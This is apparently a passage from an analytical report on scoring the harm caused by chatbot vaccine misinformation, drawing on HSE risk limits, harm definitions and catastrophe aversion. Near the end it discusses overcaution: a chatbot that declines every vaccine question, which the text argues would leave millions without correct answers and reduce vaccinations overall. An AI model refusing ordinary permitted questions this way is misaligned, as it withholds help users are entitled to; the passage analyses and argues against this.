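Some safety rules already make this distinction. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), proposes a limit for accidents at major industrial sites. The risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year. If the 1% chance of a shared error were a yearly one, it would be 50 times that limit. Independent errors would never exceed the limit, because they cause scattered deaths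 instead of one large accident. HSE based the limit on a group of installations at Canvey Island on the Thames and warns that it may not suit very different risks, so it can't simply be applied to chatbots.

HSE's limits for individuals give a different result. Averaged over all ten million users, the added risk of death is about 1 in a million in both cases, roughly the annual risk HSE considers broadly acceptable. But a person who refuses the vaccine bears an added risk of about 1 in 530, far above HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for a risk imposed on the public. It is debatable whether a chatbot "imposes" a risk on someone who takes its advice, but a misled user has hardly chosen the risk knowingly.

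### Adding up harm across people

So far every death has counted equally, whoever died. *A Quantitative Account of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), a version of the paper *Quantifying Harm* mentioned in the last section, explains why this is less neutral than it looks. It starts with harm to one person, measured against a default, which is a level of well-being that it is reasonable to expect. Harm is the lower of the default and what the person would have had under an alternative action, minus what the person actually got. If the result is negative, there is no harm.

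Suppose full health scores 1 and a long illness scores 0.4. A woman who would otherwise have stayed healthy believes a false answer, refuses the vaccine and falls ill. If the default is full health, the harm is 0.6. If the default is 0.5, on the view that nobody can expect full health in a pandemic, the harm is 0.1. The same facts give different scores, so anyone who publishes a harm score should state the default used.

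Beckers and colleagues' brief vaccination example concerns people who react badly to a vaccine, not people who refuse one. Even if a health agency knew how much each of them had suffered, and could compare one person's harm with another's, a simple total would ignore who they were. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. Most people would feel differently about the policies if one harmed people at random and the other harmed only members of a poor minority.

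To allow for this, they add a fixed penalty to the total if the average harm in any group on an agreed list exceeds the population's average by more than a set threshold. If all 1,000 victims belong to a community of 5,000, the average harm there is 0.2, compared with 0.01 in the whole population. With a threshold of 0.1, the penalty applies. A chatbot that gave a false answer in only one language could produce this pattern. The resulting vaccine refusals would cluster in one community, making an outbreak there more likely. The penalty's defect is that it applies only once, so a developer whose model already harms one group would face no further penalty for harming a second.

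Beckers and colleagues also consider weighting some probabilities more than others, an idea they take from *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* (Heidari, Barocas and colleagues, 2021). If one person in a group of 100 must suffer a harm, a government could choose Bob, toss a coin between Bob and Chloe, or hold a lottery among all 100. The expected harm is the same in each case, but people tend to exaggerate small probabilities and play down large ones. If they treat a 50% chance as 45% and a 1% chance as 5%, the perceived harm is 1 for choosing Bob, 0.9 for the coin toss and 5 for the lottery.

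Heidari and colleagues offer this as a description of public preferences, not as advice, and it would be a poor way to score vaccine misinformation. One way people come to fear vaccines is by exaggerating small probabilities. A score that did the same would give too much weight to rare side effects as well as to rare deaths from false answers, and it could favor the vaccine refusals it was meant to prevent. Beckers and colleagues describe how a similar fear led many Americans to drive instead of fly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which increased the number of deaths.

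### Extra weight for deaths that happen together

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, discuss whether many deaths at once are worse than the same number spread out. They call a risk more catastrophic if its possible death tolls vary more widely around the same average. By that definition, the shared error is more catastrophic than independent errors with the same average toll.

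The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues for giving catastrophes extra weight. He compares a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million American deaths with the certain deaths of 200 people. Both have an expected toll of 200, but he thinks the government should deal with the first risk first, because losing two thirds of the population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. His argument is persuasive for a disaster that would destroy a society, but 1,100 deaths in a population of millions would not destroy one.

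Most of the surveys that Rheinberger and Treich review found no public demand for giving extra weight to deaths that occur together. In one survey, 222 people compared a single accident on the London Underground that killed 25 to 30 people with separate accidents that killed as many in total. Only 20% thought the single accident was worse, while 67% thought the separate accidents were. But the surveys' questions were hypothetical and mostly involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and small changes in wording often altered the answers.

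HSE has argued both for and against giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. In *COMAH Safety Reports*, it asks for judgments that take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". In *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, it said that research had cast doubt on formulas that give large accidents extra weight, and it preferred the expected number of deaths.

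Giving extra weight to large death tolls can also conflict with fairness. In another experiment that Rheinberger and Treich describe, 53 people had to share out a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone a 10% risk of death, or give half the islanders a 5% risk and the other half 15%. Ten people would die on average either way, and 52 of the participants chose equal risks. Yet equal risks make the death toll slightly more variable (a variance of 9 instead of 8.75), so someone who only wanted to avoid large death tolls would have to choose the unfair option. Ralph Keeney proved in 1980 that these two aims always conflict when people's risks are independent. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich extend his analysis to risks that rise and fall together, as infections do.

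With vaccine misinformation, the best reasons to fear a shared error are specific effects, such as vaccination falling below critical coverage or hospitals running out of beds. A regulator can estimate the deaths from both and add them to the total. If it also gives the deaths extra weight because catastrophes overwhelm hospitals, it counts the same deaths twice.

Irreversibility raises a similar problem, because every death is irreversible, so Raman and colleagues' rule that irreversible harm is worse doesn't distinguish one death from another. It is more useful to ask how many refusers could change their minds in time. If half of the 6,000 refusers got vaccinated before the virus reached them, direct deaths would fall from 11 to about 6, and the score would reflect this without a special weight for irreversibility. Irreversibility is still a reason to act before the evidence is complete,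 since a developer who suspends a doubtful answer for a week can restore it afterwards. HSE notes that there are no generally agreed weights for effects such as irreversible harm to future generations.

### Objections to scoring at all

A chatbot is seldom the only reason somebody refuses a vaccine. Suppose a chatbot persuades a woman to refuse on Monday, but her brother, who believes the same rumor, would have persuaded her on Tuesday if she had still been undecided. She would have refused even without the chatbot, so by the usual test it didn't cause her refusal. Beckers and colleagues use a broader definition of causation, which allows some of the actual facts to be held fixed when considering what would have happened without the chatbot. In this case, the brother actually said nothing. If that is held fixed, the woman would have been vaccinated without the chatbot, so under the broader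 definition it did cause her refusal.

This is a good way to assign responsibility, but a threshold should usually depend on how many deaths fixing the chatbot would prevent, and here fixing it would have made no difference. The product formula handles this correctly if b measures the difference between people who got the false answer and similar people who didn't. It fails when several chatbots give the same false answer and any one of them would be enough to persuade a user. Each developer could then show that correcting its own model would save nobody. A regulator can address this by estimating the effect of correcting all of them together.

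The estimates also span a 400-fold range, even with the same error rate and number of users. With a 0.6-point effect, the Twitter study's death rate of 57 per 100,000 and no contagion, the false answers in the illustration cause about a third of a death. With a six-point effect, the rate of 360 per 100,000 implied by Higgins and colleagues' estimate, and a multiplier of 6.4, they cause nearly 140 deaths.

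But some decisions are the same across the whole range. At $10 million a life, preventing even a third of a death is worth about $3 million, which would pay for a thorough review of a chatbot's vaccine answers. With all the highest values, a shared error would kill about 14,000 people, well short of the million deaths that the experts in the Delphi study counted as catastrophic. The estimate therefore supports careful checking, but not treating the model like a biological weapon. The inputs are too uncertain to settle costly decisions between these extremes, such as whether to delay a product for six months.

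Official advice can be wrong, so a score that treats every departure from it as misinformation would sometimes penalize a model for being right. Early in 2020 it might have penalized a model for suggesting that the coronavirus was airborne, and since November 2025 it might have rewarded one for repeating the CDC's page on vaccines and autism. The best approach is to apply the National Academies' standard, the weight of the evidence at the time, and to record the date of each judgment so that reviewers can reverse it. Reviewers will sometimes misjudge the evidence too. When the evidence is mixed, a model that explains the disagreement is safer than one that picks a side, because it is less likely to present a mistake to every user as fact.

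A heavy penalty for anything that discourages vaccination could also suppress true reports of side effects. As an invented example, suppose a vaccine causes a heart problem in one of every 10,000 young men, and a warning would help half of those affected get treatment in time. Among a million vaccinated young men, silence would leave 50 more cases untreated. Suppose the warning also lowers vaccination by 0.1 percentage points, or 1,000 people, and each refusal adds a risk of 40 deaths per 100,000. With the multiplier of 2.8, those refusals would cause about one death. The warning is then worth giving unless an untreated case is less than about a fiftieth as bad as a death. A larger fall in vaccination could reverse the result, but a score that leaves out the harm done by silence will always favor saying nothing.

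A developer facing a heavy penalty might also make its chatbot decline every question about vaccines. In the illustration, this would prevent the 6,000 vaccine refusals, but it would also leave 9.9 million people without a correct answer. If correct answers raise vaccination by just 0.06 percentage points, they add about as many vaccinations as the false answers prevent. At 0.1 percentage points, declining to answer would mean 3,900 fewer vaccinations overall. Some of the people turned away would go to social media, where the answers may be worse. Raman and colleagues also cite OpenAI's warning that a model's refusals and disclaimers can make it seem humble about its limits, which may lead people to rely too heavily on the answers it does give.

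Declining to answer looks safe only when compared with users hearing nothing. Beckers and colleagues criticize a rival definition of harm for the same mistake. It compares each medical treatment with no treatment, so "if we decide not to treat any patients, we end up harming nobody". A fairer comparison is with what a chatbot's users would have read or heard without it. By that standard, a chatbot should answer questions on which the evidence is settled and send people to current medical guidance when a vaccine is too new for the chatbot's answers to be reliable. A shared error would still be possible, but it would be less likely in the months when it could do the most damage.
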